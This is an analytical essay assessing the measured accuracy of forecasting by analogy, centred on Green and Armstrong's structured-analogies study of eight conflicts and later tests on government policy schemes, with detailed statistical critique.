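# Forecasting by analogy: its measured accuracy in conflict and technology-diffusion research, and whether AI meets the conditions for it

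## What is forecasting by analogy, and how is its accuracy measured?

Forecasting by analogy means predicting how a new case will turn out from the known outcomes of similar past cases. For example, a mediator facing a strike threat might recall earlier ones, and a manufacturer planning a new appliance might look up how fast an older one sold. The new case is the *target*, and each past case that someone judges similar to it is an *analogue*. The usual alternative is *unaided judgment*, in which a person reads about the target and predicts what will happen without following a method. People who forecast artificial intelligence often use analogues such as electricity, the internet and nuclear weapons, which is one reason to ask how accurate the method has been where researchers have tested it.

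The best-known example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who assembled a team in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. He recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then turned to Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development who knew of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. According to an earlier account by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, quoted at length in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, Kahneman asked him to recall as many such teams as he could, picture each at the stage Kahneman's own team had reached, and say how long each took from there. Fox answered that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven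 to ten years. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. The team debated this for a few minutes, carried on as before, and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Fox's own written estimate was well within the optimistic range. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast until someone asked. Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called forecasting from a team's own plans and progress the inside view, and forecasting from similar cases the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. The teams Fox recalled form a *comparison class*, a group of past cases whose outcome frequencies serve as a starting estimate.

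The story is very weak evidence, as Kahneman acknowledges when he calls the close match "surely a fluke". Fox was working from memory. His answer also included a 40% chance that the book would never appear, which one finished book can neither confirm nor refute. His forecast would have fitted just as well if the team had given up in its third year.

Analogies can also be used badly. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Its officials took Milford Haven in Britain as the most comparable site and considered no others. Two critics, Stewart and Leschine, pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996, the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

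### Carrying over an outcome, carrying over parameters

A forecaster can take the predicted outcome from an analogue. For example, if earlier hostile takeover bids succeeded near the offer price, the forecaster predicts that a new one will too. Researchers on conflict forecasting mostly work this way, and the outcome is usually a choice from a short list. Fox also worked this way, but his outcome was a number of years.

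Marketing researchers more often carry over *parameters*. They fit an equation for sales growth to an earlier product and reuse some of the fitted numbers for the new one. The standard equation is the Bass model, which describes how a product spreads through people who adopt it independently and people who follow earlier adopters. The forecast is a whole curve, so it can be right in one respect and badly wrong in another. For example, an old product may help predict how quickly buyers imitate one another but not how many buyers there will eventually be.

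### Scoring the forecasts

When forecasters choose from a list of possible outcomes, the simplest score is the percentage of correct choices. Readers need to know the number of options to interpret that score, because random guessing is right 33% of the time with three options and 17% with six. Green and Armstrong tested forecasts of eight real conflicts, each with three to six options, and random guessing would have been right 28% of the time on average.

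To compare methods they used *error reduction*, the share of a comparison method's wrong forecasts that another method removes. If the comparison method is right C% of the time and the method under test X% of the time, then

error reduction = 100 × (X − C) / (100 − C).

In their study, experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time. Forecasts made with *structured analogies*, in which experts list and rate analogues and an administrator derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance, were right 46% of the time. Wrong forecasts therefore fell from 68% to 54%, a drop of 14 points and an error reduction of 21%. Compared with chance, which would be wrong 72% of the time, the drop is 18 points and the error reduction is 25%.

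The formula corrects for the number of options, so 50% correct with three options and 37.5% correct with six both count as a 25% error reduction against chance. The score is negative when a method does worse than the one it is compared with. For example, a method that is never right scores −33% if chance would be right one time in four. The same gain in accuracy produces a larger error reduction when the comparison method is already good. Going from 80% to 94% correct removes 70% of the errors, while going from 32% to 46% removes only 21%.

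Percent correct also misleads when one outcome is rare. Most countries do not collapse in a given year, so a forecaster who always predicts stability will nearly always be right. For statistical models of political crises, Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, describes averaging two percentages, the share of actual crises that the model had placed in its at-risk group and the share of stable countries that it had placed in the other group. A model that gets 65% of crises and 75% of stable countries right scores 70%. A forecaster who always predicts stability scores only 50%, with every stable country right and every crisis wrong.

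Goldstone adds that forecasts from analogies are much harder to score in this way. Judging how closely Iran in 2008 resembles Russia in 1916 takes detailed study of both, so analysts rarely make such forecasts for dozens of countries. Instead, they tend to estimate their own accuracy from how close they think the match is, which shows how confident they are but not how often their forecasts have been right.

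Forecasts of quantities, such as sales and completion times, are judged by how far off they were. *Absolute percentage error* is the size of the miss, ignoring its direction, as a percentage of the true value. Even a small miss gives a large percentage error when the true value is small, as a new product's sales usually are at the start. If a product sells 10,000, 50,000 and 90,000 units in its first three years and the forecast is 10,000 too high each year, the yearly errors are 100%, 20% and 11%. They average 44%, mostly because of the first year, which hardly matters commercially. Another measure, abbreviated MMAPE, divides each miss by the product's mean sales over its observed life, which gives 20% in this example.

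The measure ignores direction so that early and late errors don't cancel out. If half the forecasts are a week too early and half are a week too late, the average signed error is zero, so the forecasts are *unbiased* even though each one is off by a week.

Whatever the measure, the score should come from an *out-of-sample test*, which uses data that the forecaster did not use to build the forecast, because almost anyone who already knows the outcome can find an analogue that fits it.

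### Choosing the comparison

"Analogies work" can mean at least three things, depending on what the analogies have to beat.

Beating chance shows only that the analogues contain some information about the target. Beating unaided judgment shows that people forecast better with the procedure than without it, but in conflict forecasting this may be only a slightly harder test. Green and Armstrong's unaided experts, at 32%, were barely ahead of chance. Green and Armstrong also cite a 1999 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which 20 experts did no better than chance on the outcomes of foreign-policy conflicts. The comparison with unaided judgment also doesn't separate the effect of using analogies from the effect of spending longer on the problem. An expert who must list and rate past cases spends more time than one who simply answers, and the extra thought might improve the forecast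 even if it weren't about analogies.

A more demanding test of forecasting by analogy is to compare it with another formal method the forecaster could have used. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita disputed Tetlock's verdict on forecasting models, but the two agreed that a forecasting tool should be tested against alternative models as well as expert judgment. A procedure could easily forecast better than experts but worse than a simple statistical model. If that were true of analogies, there would be no reason to use them.

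### The evidence before 2004

Hardly anyone had made these comparisons before Green and Armstrong. In a 2002 conference paper on forecasting in international politics (listed with an abstract in Parus Analytics' *Forecasting Papers*), the political scientist Philip Schrodt argued against the view that his discipline should explain events but not predict them. According to Green and Armstrong, Schrodt looked for evidence on how accurately people forecast decisions in foreign-policy conflicts and found none that compared analogies with any other method.

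Green and Armstrong then did their own search, using a citation index covering 1978 to August 2004, Google and JSTOR. They also wrote to two mailing lists of forecasting and decision researchers, which together had more than 850 members. They found one relevant study. Their search terms were narrow (for the citation index, "analogies" with "forecasting" or "prediction"), so they may have missed studies that used terms such as "base rates" or "analogs". But the appeals to specialists should have caught some of those, so it seems unlikely that they missed a large body of tests.

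Retailers planning a sales promotion often rely on their buyers' judgment because they have too few records of past promotions, relative to the number of variables describing the planned one, to use the usual statistical methods. In *Applying case-based reasoning to forecasting retail sales*, McIntyre, Achabal and Miller (1993) built a system to forecast a promotion's sales. It selects the past promotions most similar to the planned one, adjusts the sales of each for any differences, and combines the adjusted figures into a single forecast. They tested it against an expert buyer at a large national retailer and wrote that it compared favorably. Green and Armstrong, summarizing the same test, wrote that the system's forecasts for two products were no more accurate than the expert's.

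These two descriptions are compatible. McIntyre and colleagues wanted to let every buyer forecast as well as the best one, so matching the expert would meet their goal, although it would not improve accuracy for someone who already employs the expert.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 123 psychology students to predict when they would finish a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. The computer secretly logged when they actually finished. One group only made a prediction. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits and described how that might happen.

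| | Prediction only | Recalled past cases | Recalled and connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished by predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Average signed error (days) | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Average absolute error (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The full procedure cut the share of students who finished later than they predicted from 70.7% to 40%, a reduction of 43%, but it did not reduce the absolute error of their predictions. The students who connected past and present were as likely to guess too late as too early, so their errors cancelled out on average without getting any smaller. Buehler and colleagues call these predictions less biased but no more accurate. Green and Armstrong mention only the gain, writing that twice as many of those who recalled analogies finished before their predicted times. That ratio holds for the third group, which also connected past and present, but recall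 alone made no significant difference.

It is also doubtful that the past cases contributed much to this result. Only 12.5% of the third group mentioned past experience when they wrote down their thoughts, and the students' predictions did not vary with their own typical finishing times. Relying on those times might have misled them. They remembered usually finishing 1.3 days before a deadline, which as a fixed rule would have predicted about 5.7 days for the one-week deadline and 12.7 for the two-week one, but the actual averages were 4.3 and 9.1. Buehler and colleagues concede that imagining a more pessimistic scenario might have had the same effect, since no group did that without reference to the past. In another of their studies, thesis students who assumed that everything would go as poorly as possible also predicted less biased completion dates, but those dates were no closer to the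 actual ones than their best guesses were.

In a further experiment, observers saw a student's past completion times, which served as the analogues, and predicted when that student would finish the tutorial. They predicted 8.8 days on average, but the students took 6.8, so the observers were too pessimistic, whereas the students had been too optimistic. The observers' typical error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students' own predictions.

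Later work on personal projects has mostly repeated the finding about bias. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) ran four studies with a total of 1,425 people, asking participants to recall how long similar projects had taken them. This made predictions less optimistic in three of the four studies. In two earlier studies, she had asked people only whether they usually finished later than they predicted. On average, they said they finished slightly later, but knowing this did not make their next prediction less optimistic.

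## How accurate were structured analogies in Green and Armstrong's conflict study?

Green and Armstrong suspected that people who use analogies without a method usually think of one that supports their forecast and then stop looking. They also assumed that experts know useful things about past cases but are poor at combining that knowledge. In structured analogies, experts therefore have to search for more cases, and someone else then turns those cases into a forecast. The procedure has five steps.

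1. The administrator writes a short and accurate description of the target, with advice from experts who are unbiased or whose biases oppose each other. Where feasible, the administrator also lists the possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases. Green and Armstrong suggest at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogues as possible, without yet considering how similar they are to the target.
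4. The expert lists the similarities and differences between each analogue and the target, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the target outcome closest to the way the analogue ended.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule. In this study, the forecast was the outcome of the analogue with the highest rating. If two analogues tied, it was the outcome with the most support from the expert's other answers.

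The paper includes a completed questionnaire for one of the conflicts, Telco Takeover. In August 2001, a rural telephone company (called Localville in the description) rejected a $6 billion takeover offer from a larger rival, Expander. The offer of $43 a share was more than 40% above Localville's share price before the bid. Localville wanted to sell only its mobile business, which Expander had already refused to buy on its own. Forecasters chose among four outcomes: (A) the bid fails completely, (B) Expander buys only the mobile business, (C) Expander takes over the company at or near $43 a share, or (D) Expander takes over the company at a substantially higher price. The expert who completed the questionnaire listed three analogues.

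| Analogue | Similarity (0–10) | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bank takeover | 8 | C |
| Government agency merger | 4 | D |
| Facility merger | 3 | B |

The forecast is C because the bank takeover has the highest rating. The other two analogues don't affect it. The expert, who had more than 20 years' experience in managing conflicts, also chose C as a personal forecast and saw almost no chance that more time would change it. The forecast was probably wrong, since only one of the twelve structured-analogies forecasts for this conflict was right.

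The example also shows that step 4 still requires much judgment. The government had ordered a merger of its agencies, and the expert matched this to a takeover at a substantial premium. Agencies have no share price, so it is unclear what the premium was. The match did not affect the forecast because the analogue had a low rating, but a doubtful match for the top analogue would change it. Green and Armstrong suggest that future studies check the facts of well-documented analogues and correct any bad matches.

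### The conflicts, the experts and the scoring

Green and Armstrong described each of the eight conflicts in no more than two pages. Three were about pay or jobs. In 55% Pay Plan, American football players demanded 55% of the league's gross revenue, and forecasters had to predict whether the players would strike and for how long. In Nurses Dispute, hospital nurses wanted a 7% rise and their employer offered 5%. Personal Grievance was about an employee who had gone to mediation over the grading of her job.

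Another three, including Telco Takeover, were business decisions. In Distribution Channel, an appliance maker asked a supermarket chain to display its products and help pay for a discount linked to customers' grocery bills. In Zenith Investment, a nationalised manufacturer had to decide whether to build one new plant, two or none. Its chairman favoured two, while its planners opposed building any.

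The last two involved governments. In Artists Protest, members of an artists' union occupied a room in their country's main museum to demand more generous state support. In Water Dispute, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. The case was a disguised version of a 1970s dispute between Iraq and Syria, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a press release about a companion study.

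Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts only where they thought it necessary. The description of one conflict, 55% Pay Plan, names the National Football League, the leaders on both sides and the year, 1982. Green and Armstrong asked experts if they recognised the situation and discarded the eight responses in which someone had identified it correctly.

To find experts, Green and Armstrong emailed ten public mailing lists, two organisations' lists, a politics department and 15 people they chose for convenience. They sent each group only the conflicts it was likely to know about. Sixty-six people took part, a response rate of about 1.3% across the main lists. The largest group, 17 people, came from the International Association of Conflict Management, although four of these were graduate students standing in for their professor. Participants made an average of about three forecasts each.

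Green and Armstrong asked for either unaided judgment or structured analogies, and asked some people in each group to discuss the problem with others, which made four versions of the task. The first mailing contained equal numbers of each version. Structured analogies took more work and drew few replies, so most of the later mailings asked for structured analogies with collaboration. At the end, Green and Armstrong sought more forecasts for the combinations of conflict and method that still had too few.

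The true outcomes did not always fit one of the options neatly, so five people who knew what had happened rated how well each option matched the outcome, with 10 for a perfect match. A forecast counted as correct if the forecaster had chosen the option with the highest median rating.

### The results

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
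| Telco Takeover | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) | 8 |
| Artists Protest | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) | 17 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) | 39 |
| Personal Grievance | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) | 5 |
| Zenith Investment | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) | 2 |
| Distribution Channel | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) | 12 |
| Water Dispute | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) | 42 |
| Nurses Dispute | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) | −16 |
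| Average | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) | 14 |

*Correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.*

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. The averages give each conflict equal weight, however many people forecast it. Counting every forecast equally instead gives similar figures, 46% and about 33%.

These figures come from a working paper dated September 2004. Green and Armstrong published the study in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2007, with the same main results in the abstract, including the 32% and 46%. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), had reported similar accuracy, with 45% for structured analogies and about one in three for unaided experts. The later paper includes most of the same forecasts, so it extends the thesis rather than independently replicating it.

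In Green and Armstrong's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), experts' forecasts were right 32% of the time, compared with 29% for 169 forecasts by university students with no particular knowledge of the subjects. The gap between the experts' 32% and the 28% expected from guessing could easily be due to chance (P = 0.30). Before talks on forecasting, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected students and experts to be. On average, they expected students to be right 30% of the time and experts 45%.

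Experience did not help the unaided experts either. Those with less than five years' experience of managing conflicts were right 36% of the time, and the rest 29%. In *The Ombudsman*, the published version of the comparison with students, Green (2007) described the experts as confident despite their low accuracy. The study measured confidence by asking experts how likely they were to change their forecast if they spent more time on it. According to INFORMS, the 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and the 35 low-confidence ones 41%.

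Experts with no method did about as well as students, and 46% is roughly the accuracy people expected of experts. Students did not use structured analogies, so the study can't show whether the procedure requires experts.

### How much rests on two conflicts?

The gains in the last column of the table add up to 109 percentage points, and 81 of those come from two conflicts, Water Dispute (42) and 55% Pay Plan (39). In the other six conflicts, structured analogies averaged 36% and unaided judgment 31%, a gain of just under five points.

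Green and Armstrong tested the overall difference with a permutation test. If the method made no difference, each of the eight gains would be as likely to favour unaided judgment as structured analogies. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of plus and minus signs for the gains, and in 11 of them the total is at least the observed 109. The probability of a total this high by chance is therefore 11/256, or 0.043, which Green and Armstrong report as P = 0.04.

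This is a one-tailed test, so it counts only the combinations that favour structured analogies. Green and Armstrong had predicted that direction, which is the usual reason for choosing such a test. A two-tailed test would also count the 11 equally extreme combinations in the other direction, raising the probability to 0.09. The result is therefore significant at the common 0.05 threshold only under the one-tailed test.

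Without Water Dispute, the one-tailed probability rises to 0.09, and without 55% Pay Plan as well it rises to 0.17. Dropping a method's two best results after seeing them is unfair to the method, however. Dropping Nurses Dispute instead leaves structured analogies ahead in all seven remaining conflicts, with an average gain of 18 points and a probability below 0.01. With so few conflicts, a single one can change the verdict. Green and Armstrong acknowledge that their conclusions rest on only eight situations and call for research on more.

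Recruiting more experts for the same conflicts would have made the accuracy estimate for Water Dispute more precise, but it wouldn't have shown whether Water Dispute is typical of the conflicts people want to forecast.

The study also scored each expert separately, although the recommended procedure uses a panel. A majority vote among the structured-analogies forecasts would have been right for Nurses Dispute, Water Dispute and 55% Pay Plan, and wrong for Telco Takeover. The published percentages don't show how the vote would have gone for the other four conflicts, because that depends on how the wrong forecasts were spread over the options.

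### Who was in the unaided group?

Of the 106 unaided forecasts, 62 came from experts whom Green and Armstrong had asked for unaided judgment. The other 44 came from experts who received the structured-analogies questionnaire but could not think of an analogue. Green and Armstrong counted these forecasts as unaided because the experts had not used structured analogies. They found that the 44 forecasts were somewhat more accurate than the 62, so in their view including them made the test harder for their method.

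That reply is reasonable for the averages, but it misses a problem with individual conflicts. For Water Dispute and Telco Takeover, all eight "unaided" forecasts for each conflict came from experts who had tried to think of analogues and failed. The largest gain in the study therefore comes from comparing experts who could think of a similar case with experts who had the same instructions and could not. Those who could not may have known less about disputes over rivers.

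The students, who had no instructions about analogues, give a rough check on this. For Water Dispute, 45% of their forecasts were right, close to the 50% for the experts with no analogue, so the baseline for that conflict doesn't look unusually low. For Telco Takeover, the students were right 10% of the time, slightly more often than the experts who used analogues.

A cleaner comparison keeps everyone in the group they started in, whether or not they followed the instructions. This is possible for the six conflicts in which some experts had been asked for unaided judgment. Calculated from the published percentages, accuracy was 43% for experts asked to use analogies, including those who thought of none, and 32% for those asked for unaided judgment. The gain of 11 points is not much less than the published 14, and it doesn't depend on Water Dispute. But it is positive in only four of the six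 conflicts, and the same one-tailed test gives a probability of 0.06.

Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the method, because Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. They wrote that random assignment was unnecessary because they wanted people for their expertise and not as a representative sample of a larger group. This seems to confuse random assignment with random sampling. They can fairly say that they did not need a random sample, which helps in generalising to other experts, but random assignment still matters for attributing a difference in accuracy to the method, however expert the participants are.

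The groups could have differed in two obvious ways. The longer questionnaire put many people off, so those who completed it may have been more diligent or more interested in the problem. The later mailings also went to different lists. Ten of the last 18 participants came from political science lists or the politics department. All four of these mailings offered Water Dispute, and two offered only that conflict. The experts on Water Dispute were therefore probably better matched to their subject than, say, the forecasters who answered about striking nurses.

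The paper doesn't report how long the unaided experts spent, so extra time could explain part of the gain. Experts who discussed their analogues with other people spent a median of 45 minutes, compared with 30 for those who worked alone, and were no more accurate, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

### Does it help to recall several analogues?

Most of the benefit came from experts who listed two or more analogues. Their forecasts were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for experts with one analogue and 34% for those with none. Green and Armstrong published this breakdown as error reductions against chance. Converted back into numbers of correct forecasts, it looks like this:

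| Conflict | No analogue | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telco Takeover | 0 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 7 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 0 of 2 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Distribution Channel | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Artists Protest | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 4 |
| Personal Grievance | 2 of 5 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| Water Dispute | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Zenith Investment | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nurses Dispute | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 4 |
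| Average | 34% | 38% | 56% |

The cells are so small that one different answer in a cell of four moves the conflict's score by 25 points and the overall average by three. Still, the advantage of several analogues over one is spread more evenly across the conflicts than the main result. It appears in six of the eight conflicts (P = 0.02, again one-tailed), and it grows slightly when Water Dispute and 55% Pay Plan are left out. In the remaining six conflicts, experts with several analogues scored 47%, while those with one scored 26%, no better than chance.

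The figures don't support the idea that this pattern arose because some conflicts are both easier to forecast and easier to find analogues for. The comparison is between experts forecasting the same conflict, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Experts also didn't think of more analogues for the easier conflicts. Seven of the 20 experts listed at least two for Telco Takeover, which almost everyone got wrong, but only four of 17 did for Nurses Dispute, which most people got right without any help.

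It is harder to rule out that people who can list several analogues are better forecasters anyway. The experts chose how many to list, and those who listed several might have done just as well without the questionnaire. But if so, the experts who could think of no analogue should have done worse than the unaided group, which presumably included some people who could have listed several. In the six conflicts that both groups forecast, the experts with no analogue were right 37% of the time and the unaided experts 32%. Without Nurses Dispute, where all three of the experts with no analogue were right, both groups were right 25% of the time. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it comes from only 28 forecasts in one group and 62 in the other, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

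Extra analogues, if they do help, might do so by letting the expert pick the best match from several cases instead of accepting the first one that came to mind. They can't add to the forecast directly, because the fixed rule counts only the top analogue. An expert who lists only one case may also have chosen it, perhaps without noticing, because it fitted a forecast already made. The questionnaire would have allowed this, since it put the list of outcomes and the request for a prediction on the same page as the analogues. The resulting forecast would in effect be an unaided judgment, and 38% is not far from the unaided 32%.

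A better test would have randomly assigned some experts to stop after one analogue and others to continue until they had several. Green and Armstrong do not claim to have separated the two explanations. They treat the number of analogues as a sign of how useful an expert is, and suggest judging people's expertise by their responses. That may be enough for an administrator deciding which forecasts to trust, but it doesn't show that requiring a second analogue would improve a forecaster's predictions.

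Many experts will have no analogue to offer. Green and Armstrong received 141 responses to the structured-analogies questionnaire, and 44 of them (31%) contained no analogue. They suggest finding people with more relevant expertise, but admit that it may be difficult to know in advance who those people are.

### Familiarity and experience

Green and Armstrong expected analogues to be more useful when the expert had been close to the events. In 50 forecasts, the expert or someone close to them, such as a wife or brother-in-law, had direct experience of the analogue. These forecasts were right 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the 45 that relied on other people's accounts (P = 0.07).

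Experts who met both criteria, listing at least two analogues and having direct experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time, compared with 39% in all other cases (P = 0.04). Green and Armstrong put the 60% in the abstracts of both the 2004 and 2007 versions, but it is based on only 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict. Neither criterion is among the hypotheses they set out before the results, and they also divided the forecasts by years of experience, self-rated experience and collaboration. When researchers try several divisions of a small data set, the best subgroup usually looks better than it is. I expect the true figure for such experts to be above 46% but below 60%.

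Experts with more general experience were not more accurate. Those with five or more years in conflict management reduced errors by 21% compared with chance, while those with less experience reduced them by 26%. Similarly, experts who rated their experience of similar conflicts highly reduced errors by 16%, while those who rated it low reduced them by 31%.

This is compatible with the finding about direct experience because the two measures are different. A mediator with 20 years' experience may never have seen a hostile takeover, while a relative newcomer may have worked at a bank during one. Accuracy seems to depend on knowing a particular case well. So INFORMS's report that people with more expertise contributed much more to structured analogies is true only if expertise means having analogues to offer.

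Collaboration didn't improve accuracy either. Experts who collaborated were right 42% of the time and those who worked alone 44%, even though the collaborators had more experience (a median of 14 years versus five). Both figures are below the overall 46% because each is an average over conflicts, and the two groups were spread differently across them. Only 22 forecasts were collaborative, and Green and Armstrong did not know what the discussions consisted of or how long the other participants spent on them. Their advice to have experts work alone makes sense as a way to save time, but the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from collaboration.

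### The fixed rule and its alternatives

After listing and rating their analogues, the experts also made their own forecasts, as in the simpler version called semi-structured analogies. These forecasts were right 42% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided judgment (P = 0.06). Most of the 14-point gain therefore came before the administrator applied any rule.

The rule added four points because experts sometimes made forecasts that disagreed with their own analogues. In the 22 cases where they did, the experts were right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time. That is a difference of only four or five correct forecasts. Experts might sometimes have good reasons to depart from an analogue, and this study is too small to show that they never should.

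Green and Armstrong also asked whether using only the top analogue wasted information. They tried four rules that used all 210 analogues for which the experts had supplied ratings and outcomes. The Telco Takeover questionnaire shows how the rules differ.

The first rule picks the outcome with the most analogues. The expert's three analogues each point to a different outcome, so the result is a tie. The second rule adds up the similarity ratings for each outcome and picks the highest total, which is C with 8 points, against 4 for D and 3 for B. The third rule divides the expert's forecasts in proportion to those totals. The expert has one forecast per analogue, so C gets 3 × 8/15 = 1.6, D gets 0.8 and B gets 0.6. The fourth rule uses the average rating for each outcome instead of the total, so that several weak analogues can't outweigh a strong one just because there are more of them. Each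 outcome here has only one analogue, so the result is the same as under the third rule.

All four rules did worse than the original, with accuracies of 39% or 40%. This is surprising because combining forecasts usually improves them, and pooling also gives more weight to experts with many analogues, who had done best in the main analysis. Since accuracy still fell, their lower-rated analogues were probably much worse guides than their top ones. This suggests that the experts' similarity ratings were informative, at least about which case was closest.

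Green and Armstrong chose their rule before testing its accuracy and tried the other four afterwards, so its lead does not come from choosing the most accurate rule after seeing the results. Other researchers have described the method differently. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes administrators as usually averaging the analogues, weighted by similarity. Averaging makes sense when the forecast is a quantity such as sales, but a strike and a settlement cannot be averaged. The 46% accuracy reported for structured analogies comes from forecasts based on the single closest analogue.

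### Analogues from after the event

The 46% may also be too high for real forecasting because experts could use analogies that a forecaster at the time would not have had. Five of the eight conflicts took place between 1961 and 1982, but experts were still sending in answers in 2003, and the instructions did not exclude cases that happened after the target. An expert on sport could therefore forecast the 1982 football dispute from a strike in the 1990s.

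The unaided experts had lived through the same decades, so hindsight may have helped them too. But structured analogies should benefit more, because the method has people search their memories for outcomes, and those decades added more to find. The description of 55% Pay Plan also included an analogue, the players' six-week strike in 1974, after which they returned without a contract. Green and Armstrong could have checked for both problems by recording the date of each analogue and leaving out the later ones, or by asking for forecasts of conflicts still unresolved.

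## Did later tests of structured analogies find the same gain?

Most later tests found a smaller gain, and in some, analogies made no difference or made the forecasts worse. Nearly all the later tests used semi-structured analogies, the version without the fixed rule. In Green and Armstrong's study, that version reduced error by 15% compared with unaided judgment, so the later results should be compared with that figure rather than the 21% for the full procedure.

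The later researchers also moved from conflicts to government schemes and large projects. They mostly asked for a quantity, such as the share of eligible people who would take up an offer, which is harder to take from a past case than an outcome such as "the strike failed".

### Savio's experiments with government schemes

In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies*, Savio (2010) looked for a quick way to predict how well a subsidy would work before a government paid for a full assessment. He first asked 31 undergraduates to forecast the effects of three disguised policies, with 15 minutes for each. Students who used analogies had 1% more error than those who did not, based on the ratio of the two groups' average errors for each policy, averaged across the three policies.

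Savio then ran a pilot with eight officials from the environment directorate of a large European institution, four for each method. Analogies did worse on all three policies, with 22% more error on average. The officials had trouble recalling similar policies and did not know how the ones they recalled had turned out. Savio concluded they were only "semi-experts". Almost all specialised in areas such as nature and biodiversity, and his contact had picked them because they worked nearby. These explanations are reasonable, but he arrived at them after seeing the result.

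Savio ran a third experiment, with 21 students, to improve the questionnaire, and did not report how accurate their forecasts were. The students told him it was too difficult to recall the outcomes of analogues and put numbers on them, so he had later participants match each analogue to one of five ranges, much as Green and Armstrong had done.

The last two experiments applied this new form to three vehicle scrappage schemes, in which a government pays people to trade in old cars. Among postgraduates with training in forecasting, analogies reduced error by 1%. For the other experiment, Savio contacted more than 90 people to find ten experts from ministries, research centres, charities and consultancies. Among them, analogies reduced error by 7% on average. The experts who used analogies had 38% less error on the first scheme and 20% less on the second, but 64% more on the third.

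The ranges show what went wrong. A is the lowest and E the highest.

| Scheme | Correct range | Range of each expert's closest analogue |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | A, A, A, B, A |
| Second | A | A, A, A, B, A |
| Third | E | A, D, A, B, A |

For four of the five experts, the closest analogue pointed to the same range every time. Many of the experts reused some of the same analogues for all three schemes. This worked for the first two, which had low take-up, but failed for the third, where people used about 93% of a £1.8 billion budget in four months. Green and Armstrong's fixed rule would have been right in 8 of the 15 cases, compared with 10 for ticking range A every time.

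Savio also had the governments' own forecasts for these schemes, which are a more practical benchmark than unaided judgment. For the first scheme, the government was off by 0.35 percentage points, while the experts with analogies were off by 4.9 on average. For the second, the experts with analogies were the most accurate of the three groups. For the third, the government was off by 60 points, the experts with analogies by 32 and the unaided experts by 20. Because a different method was most accurate for each scheme, it is hard to recommend any of them over the others.

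Savio and Nikolopoulos (2013), in *A strategic forecasting framework for governmental decision-making and planning*, concluded that structured analogies could be a strategic tool for government officers, but the experiments in the thesis only weakly support that conclusion.

### Two digital policies

In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues recruited 55 experts to forecast the results of two schemes run by an EU government. One gave university students up to €400 towards a laptop. The other offered parents of high-school pupils free training in internet safety, a certificate and two months of broadband. Twenty experts used unaided judgment, 20 used semi-structured analogies, ten took part in a Delphi survey and five met as a discussion group.

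| Question | Outcome | Unaided | Analogies | Delphi | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who bought a laptop | 87% | 11.6 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Weeks until half had joined | 3.5 | 214.3 | 145.7 | 111.4 | 71.4 |
| Parents trained | 52.2% | 46.9 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 5.4 |
| Parents certified | 31.3% | 56.2 | 44.1 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
| Parents who took the broadband | 15.0% | 146.0 | 190.7 | 166.7 | 100.3 |
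| Mean | | 95.0 | 87.0 | 69.4 | 43.3 |

*Average error as a percentage of the outcome.*

The fall from 95.0 to 87.0 is an error reduction of 8.4%. Analogies did worse than unaided judgment on two of the five questions, and the whole gain depends on the question about weeks. Without that question, the mean error is 65% for unaided judgment and 72% for analogies.

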